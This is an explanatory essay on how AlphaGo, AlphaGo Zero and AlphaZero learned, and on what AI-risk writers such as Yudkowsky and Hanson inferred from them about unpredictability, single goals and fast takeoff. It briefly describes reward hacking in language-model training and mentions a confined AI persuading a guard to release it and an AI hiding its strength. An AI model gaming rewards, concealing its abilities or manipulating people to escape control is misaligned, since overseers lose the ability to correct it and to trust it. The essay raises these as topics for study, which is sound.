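# How AlphaGo and AlphaZero shaped expectations about AI trained by reinforcement learning

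## How the three programs learned to play, and the four intuitions drawn from them

AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are game-playing programs built between 2015 and 2018 by DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Plaat recalls in *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on the programs' methods, that specialists had thought play at that level was at least ten years away. AlphaGo Zero then became stronger still without learning from human games, and AlphaZero extended the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

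The programs also became evidence in arguments about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. People who worried about alignment had long reasoned about powerful optimizers, meaning systems that search for actions or plans that score highly on some objective, but they had few real examples. After the Seoul match they had AlphaGo, which had learned most of its skill from data and play and sometimes made moves that experts could not explain. The conclusions they drew shaped a decade of expectations about advanced AI. Some of those conclusions fit later systems much better than others, largely because of how the programs worked.

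### Choosing a move without trying them all

A Go player has about 250 legal moves to choose from each turn, and a game lasts around 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. Chess is smaller, with about 35 moves to choose from over 80 or so turns, but it is also far too large to search completely. From the 1950s, chess programs used a method called minimax. They looked ahead as far as time allowed, tried every move in case a harmless-looking one hid an attack, and scored the final positions with a formula that people had written. This worked badly in Go, partly because nobody could write a good formula for who was ahead.

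Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which dates from 2006, runs its simulations on moves that look promising or underexplored and never examines many of the others. Plaat, who began his career working with minimax, says that accepting missed moves upset the field's whole outlook. MCTS played Go much better than minimax did, but still only as well as a strong amateur.

DeepMind added neural networks to guide the search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes two main ones. The policy network takes a board position and returns a probability for each legal move, so the search can concentrate on a few moves. The value network takes a position and returns a single number estimating who will win, so the search doesn't have to follow every line of play to the end of the game.

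### AlphaGo: human games first, then self-play

AlphaGo's training began with imitation. DeepMind trained the policy network on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the move the human had played. After this training, it predicted the human move 57% of the time in games not used in training.

The next stage used reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. A copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. This is called self-play because the program produces its own data. The only rewards were +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After a win, the update made all of the network's moves in that game more likely, and after a loss it made them all less likely. This method is crude because it also reinforces blunders in won games, but over enough games, good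 moves appear in wins more often than bad ones do. The improved network beat the purely imitative one in more than 80% of their games.

DeepMind then trained the value network to predict results from 30 million self-play positions, each taken from a different game. An earlier attempt with whole human games had failed because neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share a result, so the network memorized results instead of learning to judge positions.

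During a match, MCTS judged each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a fast, rough playout to the end of the game. It relied on the imitative network for candidate moves, even though RL had produced a stronger one. Silver and colleagues found that this made AlphaGo play better, and guessed that the reason was that people consider a varied set of promising moves while RL narrows in on a single best one. The version that played Lee Sedol was similar, but had larger networks and a value network trained on AlphaGo's own games. So the AlphaGo of 2016 was more humanlike than its reputation suggests, because it began its search roughly where a good human player would have looked.

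### The AlphaGo Zero loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that learned without human games. It has one network instead of two, uses no rollouts, and starts from random settings. The network takes as input the current board, the seven positions before it, and whose turn it is. It outputs a list of move probabilities, **p**, covering the 361 points of the board plus the option to pass, and a value, v, between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win).

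Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and walks down the tree of positions examined so far, at each step taking the move with the highest score under this rule:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here s is a position and a is a move available in it. Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. P(s,a) is the probability the network gave the move when it first evaluated s. N(s,a) is the number of times simulations have taken the move, and the sum under the root adds up those counts over every available move b. The constant c sets how much weight exploration gets. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates that position once. The program then averages that value into Q for every move along the path and adds one to each move's N.

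For example, suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position and c is 1. Move A has Q = 0.55, P = 0.4 and 60 visits, so it scores 0.55 + 0.4 × 10/61, or about 0.62. Move B looks slightly worse, with Q = 0.50 and P = 0.1, but it has had only 3 visits, so it scores 0.50 + 0.1 × 10/4 = 0.75. The next simulation therefore tries B. If B's average stays at 0.50, five more visits shrink its bonus enough for A to lead again. If those visits lead to good positions, B's Q rises and the search keeps trying it, so the program can end up playing a move that the network rated as unlikely.

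When the simulations are done, the program converts the visit counts into a second set of move probabilities, **π**, which are usually much better than the network's original ones. After its longest training run, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its top choice without search and 5,185 with search. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning three games in four.

The program then plays a whole game against itself this way. For the first 30 moves it picks moves at random in proportion to **π**, which keeps the games varied, and after that it takes the most visited move. It also adds some noise to P at the root of the tree so that any legal move might be tried. When the game ends, the program scores it by the rules of Go and gives every position a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.

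Training pushes the network towards the search's choices and the final result. The quantity to reduce, called the loss, is

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c′‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. If the network put a position at v = 0.2 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term multiplies each of the search's probabilities by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds these up and flips the sign. It is smallest when **p** matches **π**. The last term is regularization, a small penalty on the size of the network's parameters θ that discourages memorizing. (The constant c′ is unrelated to the c in the search rule, although the original paper writes both as c.) A better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search supplies better targets for training the next network. After every 1,000 training steps,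 the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it took over generating games.

The loss trains the network to predict what the search will choose and how the game will end, and no term in it rewards winning. The program plays to win because of the search, a procedure that DeepMind's engineers wrote by hand and that keeps steering towards positions with high predicted value. This is easy to forget when people talk about what AlphaGo Zero "wanted".

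"Without human knowledge" means that the program was given no human strategy. It did have a perfect copy of the rules, which let it simulate any sequence of moves exactly and score the outcome with certainty. Few problems outside games come with such a simulator. The program's designers also matched the network to the grid of the board and used Go's symmetry under rotation and reflection. Silver and colleagues list these things and note that the approach applies most directly to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden.

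### AlphaZero and the three programs side by side

AlphaZero tested whether the loop depended on Go. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues ran nearly the same algorithm on all three games. They made the value represent the expected result, since chess games can be drawn, and dropped the symmetry tricks, since pawns move only forwards. They also stopped testing new networks against old ones and kept updating one instead. Only the method was general, because each game still had its own network, trained from scratch, and a chess AlphaZero could not play Go.

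AlphaZero's search was more selective than chess programmers had thought wise. It won its match against Stockfish, the leading conventional program, though it examined about 60,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish examined 60 million. The table's figure of 800 simulations per training move comes from the preprint, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

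| Program | Human data | Search | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | 30 million positions from online games | MCTS with separate policy and value networks, plus rollouts | Imitation of human moves, then RL through self-play, then a value network fitted to self-play results |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | None | MCTS with one network and no rollouts; 1,600 simulations per training move | Self-play from random settings; the network learns to match the search and predict the winner |
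| AlphaZero (2017 preprint, 2018 paper) | None | As in AlphaGo Zero; 800 simulations per training move | The same loop for Go, chess and shogi, with a separate network for each |

### How language models learn

Most people now use "AI" to mean language models, which are trained in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains a neural network on an enormous amount of human-written text to predict each next fragment of a word from everything before it. A language model therefore starts out shaped by the way people describe the world. AlphaGo learned to imitate human Go moves through the same kind of training.

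RL from human feedback (RLHF) is one way to turn a pretrained model, which continues text, into a helpful assistant. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, the developer trains a second network to predict those judgements, and RL then makes the model more likely to write answers that the second network scores highly. This reward is an estimate of what people approve of, so it can be wrong in ways that the score of a Go game cannot. If RL optimizes strongly enough for it, the model may find answers that score well for bad reasons. Scoring well on a reward in a way its designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

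RL with verifiable rewards replaces the human judge with a program wherever a program can check the answer, as it can for many problems in mathematics and code. The model writes a chain of thought, which is the text it produces before its answer. The checker marks the answer right or wrong, and training makes whatever text led to right answers more likely. This resembles the self-play stage of the 2016 AlphaGo more than the AlphaGo Zero loop, because one result at the end determines the reward for a long string of choices, and there is usually no tree search to supply better targets along the way. Reward hacking remains possible, because code can pass a test without doing the job the test was meant to check.

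Improvements in AI capability increasingly come from training after the pretraining stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) writes that the latest models in Google's Gemini series use some of the techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, though he does not specify which.

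### Four intuitions

Before 2016, writers on AI risk described dangerous AI mostly through thought experiments. The best known was the paperclip maximizer, an AI that takes control of all the matter it can reach because its only goal is to make more paperclips. They expected such a system to hide any conflict with its programmers until it was sure of winning. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that an AI able to improve its own design might leap ahead of everyone else, an event the two called "foom".

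Go gave these ideas a concrete example, from which people drew four intuitions. Any one of them could be right while the others are wrong, so each case, from Move 37 to the AI mathematics of 2026, is evidence only about the intuitions it bears on.

The *unpredictability intuition* holds that people cannot foresee a stronger optimizer's moves, and may not understand them even after seeing them. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016), written during the Seoul match, distinguishes these two claims. It attributes the weaker claim, that people cannot foresee the moves, to search, because the program considers more possibilities than a person has time for. It attributes the stronger claim, that people may not understand the moves afterward, to missing knowledge. Yudkowsky compares this to someone in the 11th century who sees the diagram of an air conditioner and dismisses it because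 they don't know how pressure relates to heat. Move 37 in the second game, which commentators first took for a mistake, became the standard example.

AlphaGo Zero prompted the *alien-concepts intuition*, that a system which learns without human examples will think in concepts that people lack. The original evidence is mixed. Silver and colleagues trained a comparison network on human games and found that it predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played much worse, which suggested to them that self-play had led to a qualitatively different strategy. Yet AlphaGo Zero's first choice matched the professional's move in about half of all positions, although it had trained on no human games. It also independently found standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries. A different strategy doesn't have to involve different concepts, and move statistics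 alone aren't enough to establish whether it does.

The *single-goal intuition* probably matters most for alignment. This is the idea that training on reward produces an agent that pursues one objective and discards everything the objective leaves out. Human players build up a visible lead because it feels safe. AlphaGo's reward was the same for a win by half a point as for a win by fifty, and Yudkowsky interpreted its narrow-looking games as a program discarding something people had assumed was part of trying to win. He suggested predicting such a system purely from where its moves lead, as if it had no psychology. In discussions of AI, choosing actions by their expected effect on a desired outcome is usually called consequentialism, a usage unrelated to the ethical theory of that name. Yudkowsky soon added a note conceding that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game had weakened part of his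 interpretation, since the close games might have been a quirk of the search. The point about the reward still stands, but it is much less clear whether it extends to systems whose reward is less tidy than a Go result and which have no hand-written search pushing towards it.

The last of the four, the *fast-ascent intuition*, is that once a learning method works, it can pass through the human range of ability in days. If that is right, developers would have very little time to notice and fix problems. The 2008 argument had relied on self-improvement. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, from October 2017, Yudkowsky wrote that Go had shown something like foom without self-improvement, after three days of self-play had surpassed centuries of accumulated human skill. He granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate all its own experience. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9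 million games in those three days, with about 0.4 seconds of computation per move, and never had to wait for events in the outside world.

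## Move 37: a winning move that experts took for a mistake (2016)

AlphaGo played its most famous move on March 10, 2016, about an hour into its second game against Lee Sedol. Playing Black, it put a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth line. This move, called a shoulder hit, presses the opponent's stone towards the edge, so the opponent gets territory there while the attacker gains influence over the middle of the board. Players routinely make this exchange against a third-line stone, but doing so against a fourth-line stone gives the opponent a wider strip of territory, which players had long thought was too much to give away.

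Michael Redmond, a professional player commenting on the English-language broadcast, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, because he assumed somebody had entered the move wrongly. Fan Hui, the European champion AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 five months earlier, found the move odd at first and then beautiful. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to answer it, and lost the game on move 211. He told reporters he was speechless and had never felt ahead, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016).

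Within days, the news site Quartz linked Move 37 to the fear that machines will pursue the goals we give them in unforeseen and catastrophic ways. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the 2016 AlphaGo paper, was still using the move as an example in 2024.

Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, the figure usually quoted with the story. This is an estimate of how often a strong human would choose the move, which is what AlphaGo's policy network had learned to predict. There were about 325 empty points on the board, so someone choosing among them at random would have chosen this one roughly thirty times as often. The exact figure deserves some caution because Silver and colleagues reported how often the network's top choice matched the human move, which doesn't establish whether moves rated at 1 in 10,000 are played that rarely.

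### How search can choose a move with a prior of 0.0001

A move's prior is the probability that the policy network gave it. AlphaGo's selection rule gives a move with a low prior a smaller exploration bonus, but the bonus keeps growing as simulations pass through the position without trying the move. Eventually the search tries it, and after that the move's value matters much more than its prior.

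Suppose an ordinary move has a prior of 0.5 and an average value of 0.10, which corresponds to a 55% chance of winning. The surprising move has a prior of 0.0001 and starts with a value of 0 because the search hasn't tried it. The exploration constant c is 5, the setting Silver and colleagues used against Fan Hui. The ordinary move gets 60% of the early simulations.

| Simulations so far | Ordinary move: visits and score | Surprising move: visits and score |
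|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,000 visits; 0.10 + 0.042 = 0.142 | 0 visits; 0 + 0.050 = 0.050 |
| 55,500 | 33,300 visits; 0.10 + 0.018 = 0.118 | 0 visits; 0 + 0.118 = 0.118 |
| 55,501 | 33,300 visits; 0.10 + 0.018 = 0.118 | 1 visit; 0.20 + 0.059 = 0.259 |
| 89,000 | 33,300 visits; 0.10 + 0.022 = 0.122 | 33,500 visits; 0.20 + 0.000 = 0.200 |

The search first tries the surprising move after about 55,500 simulations. In this example the resulting position gets a value of 0.20, which means a 60% chance of winning. If later visits confirm that value, every further simulation goes to the same move. By 89,000 simulations it has the most visits, and AlphaGo plays the most visited move. This total is realistic, because a single processor thread could run about 1,000 rollouts a second and the larger version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui had 1,202 processors.

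If the first visit had returned a value of −0.10, the search wouldn't have revisited the move until about 670,000 simulations had run. A low prior can therefore keep the search from returning to a good move for a long time if the first evaluation is wrong.

These values are invented, but the mechanism shows where human knowledge entered. The policy network, trained on 160,000 human games, gave Move 37 a very low probability, which the value network and the rollouts had to outweigh. The value network was itself trained on games played by a program that had started out imitating people. Move 37 is good evidence that search and learned judgement can override habits learned from humans, but it isn't evidence about learning from scratch, because this version of AlphaGo hadn't learned that way.

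### Yudkowsky's concepts

Yudkowsky wrote his essay after this game and posted it while AlphaGo was winning the third. He used the match to illustrate several ideas about powerful optimizers that he previously had to explain with imaginary machines.

One is the *unforeseen maximum*: the best way to score on an objective may be one its designers never considered. AlphaGo's reward ignored the margin of victory, so the best play differed from building the visible lead that people aim for. Suppose AlphaGo can choose between a quiet line of play that wins by half a point 99% of the time and an ambitious line that wins by twenty points 90% of the time. For simplicity, assume each line loses by the same margin it wins by. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the quiet line has an expected reward of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and the ambitious one 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, so AlphaGo chooses the quiet line. If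 the reward were the margin in points, the expected rewards would be 0.49 and 16, and AlphaGo would choose the ambitious line.

A spectator who counts territory after the quiet choice sees a nearly even game, though the program is ten times less likely to lose than it would have been in the ambitious line. Yudkowsky suspected that this had happened in Seoul, and that Lee's chances had slowly fallen while the boards looked balanced. The fifth game fits his description fairly well. Redmond called it close throughout and found it hard to tell who was ahead, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), a log of the match. In *Game 5*, a commentary written for DeepMind, Fan used the program's data to report that AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances rose from 56% at move 26 to 76% at move 80 and 92% at move 144. These figures are the program's assessment of its own position,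 but it did go on to win the game.

An agent is *instrumentally efficient*, relative to you, if you can't spot a way for it to do better. If you think X is the best move and an efficient program plays Y, you should conclude that you overrated X or underrated Y. Yudkowsky compared this to share prices, which do sometimes turn out to be wrong, though a person who thinks they can see the error just by looking is probably mistaken.

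Once a program is that good, he argued, psychological explanations of its play stop being useful. People could say of early chess programs that they moved the queen too much or didn't understand the centre of the board. For a modern one, he proposed imagining a time machine that looks into the future and outputs a move that will lead to a win. Real programs fall short of this, but a person without computer help can't predict in which direction they will err. The same method would apply to a paperclip maximizer, where one would ask which action leads to the most paperclips and ignore the machine's character. This allows confident predictions about the final outcome but only very weak ones about the next step, since anyone who could predict AlphaGo's exact moves would play as well as AlphaGo.

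The other two concepts are versions of the unpredictability intuition. In the weaker one, *cognitive uncontainability*, the agent's best option lies outside the set that people considered. The air conditioner illustrates *strong cognitive uncontainability*. The 11th-century reader might understand cooling a house by evaporating water, because sweat works in a similar way, but more time with the diagram wouldn't help them understand the air conditioner. Yudkowsky thought Go showed this strong version on a small scale, and expected much more of it in domains whose rules people don't fully know. His example of such a domain was the brain of a human guard whom a confined AI is trying to persuade to let it out.

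He cautioned against comparing AlphaGo's late wins to the behaviour of an AI that hides its strength until it can't lose, despite the resemblance. AlphaGo had trained against itself and probably had no model of human opponents. The boards happened to look even because of the nature of Go and the way people play against something stronger.

### Game 4 and "superhuman with bugs"

AlphaGo lost the fourth game on March 13. It had a strong position until Lee, playing White, wedged a stone into the middle of the board at move 78. AlphaGo answered with a mistake and later resigned.

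Google DeepMind gives Lee's wedge the same odds as Move 37, 1 in 10,000. Hassabis said in an interview that AlphaGo had put it lower still, according to *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a discussion on a Go forum. The way AlphaGo searched helps to explain why one unlikely move worked for it and the other worked against it. When AlphaGo chose Move 37, every simulation started from the position in which that move was available. The wedge was a possible reply further down the tree, in a position that only some of the simulations reached, so AlphaGo had probably hardly searched it before Lee played it. But AlphaGo then had a chance to search the new position directly and still went wrong, so it presumably misjudged the position as well. The wedge could also be answered. KataGo, a free Go program that learned through self-play and is much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, keeps a comfortable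 lead after it, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a computer review of the game.

In Game 4, AlphaGo played bad moves that were hard to recognize as mistakes, because Move 37 had just taught observers to distrust their own judgment. *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google's DeepMind AI*, a news report from the day, describes baffling moves that left commentators unsure what to think. After Lee's three defeats, it was reasonable to suspect that the moves were brilliant in some way people couldn't see.

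In notes he added after this loss, Yudkowsky conceded the point about close games and also admitted that he was surprised. He described AlphaGo as probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to follow, but a few really were stupid. He called the range in which a machine is partly superhuman but still beatable the Kasparov Window, and said it might be wider than he had thought. His institute, MIRI, hadn't worked through such cases in much detail because they depend heavily on how each system is built. He kept his original claims for chess, where programs had left that range years earlier. The range turned out to be very wide in Go, where researchers were still finding ways to beat far stronger programs from 2022 onward.

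The concession matters most for the time machine comparison. Yudkowsky had argued that knowing how AlphaGo computes doesn't help you predict how its play will differ from simply winning. Game 4 suggests that it sometimes does. Someone who knew that the search neglects replies with a tiny prior probability would have had some idea where to look for a weakness, while someone picturing a time machine would have had no reason to look. Every system so far might have bugs, so it is useful to know how a system works.

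A stranger case came in the fifth game, when AlphaGo exchanged moves 58 and 59 and a group of its own stones died. Fan checked the program's data and found that its estimated chance of winning had hardly changed. He still thought the choice was foolish as an attempt to find the best move, although the dead stones soon made a large gain possible elsewhere. A program that doesn't try to maximize its points can waste them without much affecting its chance of winning, and observers will find it very hard to tell this from a blunder.

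### Could people understand the move afterwards?

Nobody on the broadcast foresaw Move 37. The stronger claim, that people couldn't understand it once they had seen it, has done less well.

Later analysis mostly supports the move but makes it look less extraordinary. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made one exchange first and then played on the same point. By KataGo's evaluation, though, the move barely changed either side's chances, there were alternatives about as good, and Lee answered it correctly. Google DeepMind calls the move pivotal. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay on a University at Buffalo web page, argues that the move didn't win the game analytically but was a blow to Lee in human terms. He ended up playing on one-minute time allowances and seemed to stumble. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean professional quoted by Google, also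 blamed Lee's mistakes in overtime.

The move also doesn't seem to have depended on exceptionally deep calculation. A recent KataGo network, trained through self-play, gives it a probability of about 25% before any search, which makes it one of the natural candidates. AlphaGo's policy network, trained on human games, gave it a low probability that the search had to outweigh.

Whether anyone can explain the move depends on what counts as an explanation. AlphaGo chose it because the search visited it most often, but knowing that teaches a player nothing. The lines of play that follow are short and not especially complicated. It is harder to judge whether the resulting shapes will be worth having fifty or a hundred moves later, and strong players judge this by feel. Nobody can describe that feeling well enough for a beginner to find similar moves. The same is true of much ordinary professional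 play, so the difficulty of explaining move 37 is weak evidence that AlphaGo's thinking was alien.

The air conditioner is therefore a poor comparison, because an 11th-century reader lacks the physics to understand it, while professionals in 2016 already had the relevant concepts, such as influence, territory and the strength of a group, and seem to have weighed them slightly wrongly. Fan describes another surprising move, AlphaGo's 40th in the fifth game, which nobody had imagined but everyone accepted on sight. He explains it in standard Go vocabulary, saying that the stone loosely connects White's groups on the left and right, limits Black at the top and starts to enclose the centre.

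### How human play changed

If AlphaGo's moves had stayed incomprehensible, people could have copied them but not learned much else from them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They used 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each move, they had KataGo choose its own best move and estimate the chance of winning after each of the two. If the human move leaves a 50% chance and KataGo's would leave 52%, the human move scores 98 out of 100.

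The average quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and other superhuman programs became available. Players also took fewer moves than before to reach a sequence that no earlier professional game in the database contained.

Shin and colleagues then compared novel moves, the first in each game to depart from previously recorded games, with all other moves. Before the programs arrived, novel moves were worse than the others by about 0.61 percentage points of winning chance. After AlphaGo, the other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by about 1.11, which shrank the gap to 0.09.

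Shin and colleagues tested whether players were just memorizing the computer's openings. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but when the researchers removed those, the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 about 99% of games have reached a sequence that no earlier game contains. Players also improved at replying just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line, when a memorized sequence would no longer apply. Novelty still rose when the researchers added 600,000 computer-generated moves to the record as if they had been played before 2016, so that copying them would not count as new.

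I would be hard to explain all this by memory alone.

Players had evidently learned something they could apply to positions they had never seen. Shin and colleagues cite an earlier version of *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) as independent confirmation that the quality of play rose. Their own study is still a before-and-after comparison, and it rates moves with KataGo, so players who had learned to play like similar programs would score well partly for that reason. It also can't separate the effect of watching AlphaGo from the effect of practising at home with a superhuman program.

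Zhou Ruiyang, a world champion quoted by Google DeepMind (2017), said that players felt freer and that no move was impossible any more. But many amateurs stopped playing certain openings without much understanding of why, because stronger players told them the computer rated those openings poorly.

So the weaker form of the unpredictability intuition holds, while the limit described by the stronger form has been more temporary than permanent in Go. It is unclear how far this extends beyond Go. Yudkowsky had already pointed out that people know the rules of Go completely. A player puzzled by a move can try a different reply, see how the program responds, and repeat this thousands of times without risk. Someone deciding whether to carry out an AI's plan for a company or an army may have only one chance to try it.

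## AlphaGo Zero's three days: an argument about speed and a template for alignment (2017)

DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero on October 18, 2017, nineteen months after the Seoul match. Within days, Yudkowsky said he thought it showed how fast AI could improve, while Paul Christiano, an OpenAI researcher who also worked on AI risk, thought its training loop might be a model for building powerful systems that stay aligned.

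### Two training runs

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice, starting from random settings each time. In the shorter run, it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours. Plaat points out that AlphaGo Lee had needed several months of training. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, that after three days the program won all 100 games of a match against AlphaGo Lee.

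The longer run used a deeper network and was compared with a stronger opponent, AlphaGo Master. Master had won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals and then beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. AlphaGo Zero surpassed Master after 21 days, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*.

| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 days | About 40 days |
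| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Earlier version overtaken | AlphaGo Lee, after 36 hours | AlphaGo Master, after 21 days |
| Match at the end of training | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

The 89–11 result is close to what the Elo ratings predict. DeepMind rated the 40-day program at 5,185 and Master at 4,858, a lead of 327 points. On this scale the stronger player should score 1/(1 + 10^(−327/400)), or about 87%.

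People often confuse AlphaGo Zero's three-day and 40-day runs. In his post, Yudkowsky mentions three days of self-play and the strongest AlphaGo yet in the same sentence, but the strongest version came from the 40-day run. In three days, AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to playing far better than AlphaGo Lee, but it was still weaker than AlphaGo Master.

### Four chips to play, thousands to train

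AlphaGo Zero played its matches on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's specialized chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee had used 48. The figure of four understates the computing power the program needed, because it leaves out training.

DeepMind didn't say how many machines generated the training games. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, an outside analysis, estimates the number from published figures. At 211 moves per game and 0.4 seconds per move, 4.9 million games take about 414 million seconds, so one machine would have needed 13 years. Finishing in three days would have taken about 1,595 machines. With four TPUs each, they would have used 6,380 TPUs, which would have cost about $3 million to rent at March 2018 prices. The game length and the number of TPUs per machine are assumptions, but the total is plausible because DeepMind reported using 5,000 TPUs to generate games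 for AlphaZero a few weeks later. The 40-day run needed six times as many games, from a network that took more compute to run.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much computation to train as AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet's developers trained it in under a week on two graphics cards. OpenAI attributes most of the increase to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

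AlphaGo Zero could train in three days because of DeepMind's supply of chips as well as the learning method. Measured in games, it learned slowly. Someone who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to get through the 4.9 million games it trained on.

### Yudkowsky's argument against Hanson

Yudkowsky's post, which MIRI published, returned to his 2008 debate with Hanson. As Yudkowsky remembered it, Hanson thought the basic design of an AI system mattered less than its accumulated knowledge of each field and the specialized parts that many companies would build and sell to one another. On that view, no laboratory could get far ahead, because each would depend on the others for parts.

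AlphaGo Zero seemed to count against this. It discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go, including standard openings and expert teaching, and became stronger. Yudkowsky recalled saying in the debate that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and thought Go had borne this out. DeepMind had also pulled ahead with a simple design, without needing a market full of suppliers. If others couldn't copy it, he wrote, it was because they lacked Google's chips, DeepMind's skill at getting known ideas to work, or both.

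In about two years, computer Go went from programs that couldn't come close to beating a professional to one so strong that DeepMind was losing interest in human opponents. People did this by improving and simplifying the design, without any self-improvement by the AI. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

He also anticipated the objection that Go is a special case because a program can generate all its own experience. He answered that people had the same rules and the same freedom to practise, yet still took centuries. Anyone who expected slow progress elsewhere would now have to assume that people had spent centuries gathering many facts about the world that even a very fast thinker would find hard to learn, and that an AI couldn't quickly absorb these facts from people. He wanted this assumption written down so that everybody could watch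 for evidence against it.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson agreed that an economy run by AI could grow faster than today's. But he doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across the full range of tasks in the economy, and he thought AlphaGo Zero provided little evidence on this question.

Hanson pointed out that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs. Sorting algorithms order lists far faster than any clerk, and linear regression predicts many things better than experts do. AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool. The design of a simple tool can matter a great deal, but most useful software combines many tools in complicated ways, and the main difficulty is managing that complexity. For a small team to outgrow the world, it would have to discover the last tool needed, after which a few obvious combinations would do almost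 every job. Hanson thought this unlikely but conceded that it would be hard to disprove.

After the original AlphaGo's success, he had suggested that he could be persuaded by a dataset of software projects showing that some class of AI programs produced bigger and more general jumps than ordinary software. One game-playing program, however impressive, couldn't establish that. He also estimated that at past rates of progress, human-level AI might be centuries away.

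### How well the two positions hold up

Yudkowsky was right that AlphaGo Zero became stronger without human games, but dropping those games explains only a small part of the improvement. DeepMind rated Master, which had also started from human games, 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero another 327 points higher. Master therefore accounts for more than three quarters of the total rise. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) credits much of the progress after AlphaGo to residual networks, which make very deep networks easier to train, along with merging the policy and value networks and learning from search.

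Plaat describes how AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences in roughly the order a student learns them, from beginner to advanced, and later came to favor its own variations. After watching a few games, Mok Jin-seok, who directed South Korea's national Go team, said it seemed to play more like a human than earlier versions had. If human Go knowledge had been as poor as Yudkowsky suggested, a program learning alone would have been unlikely to rediscover so much of it. The overlap is also some evidence against the intuition that an AI's concepts would be alien to us.

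DeepMind's lead was large but didn't last. A week after the announcement, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released Leela Zero, an open-source program based on the published method. ELF OpenGo, another open-source version, reached a superhuman level after two weeks on 2,000 graphics chips. By early 2019, KataGo was learning about ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). Copying the method took work, though. Plaat notes that DeepMind didn't always explain the settings it published, and that other teams spent a lot of time on tuning. These projects also all relied on DeepMind publishing its method, and a company that kept such a method secret might stay ahead for longer.

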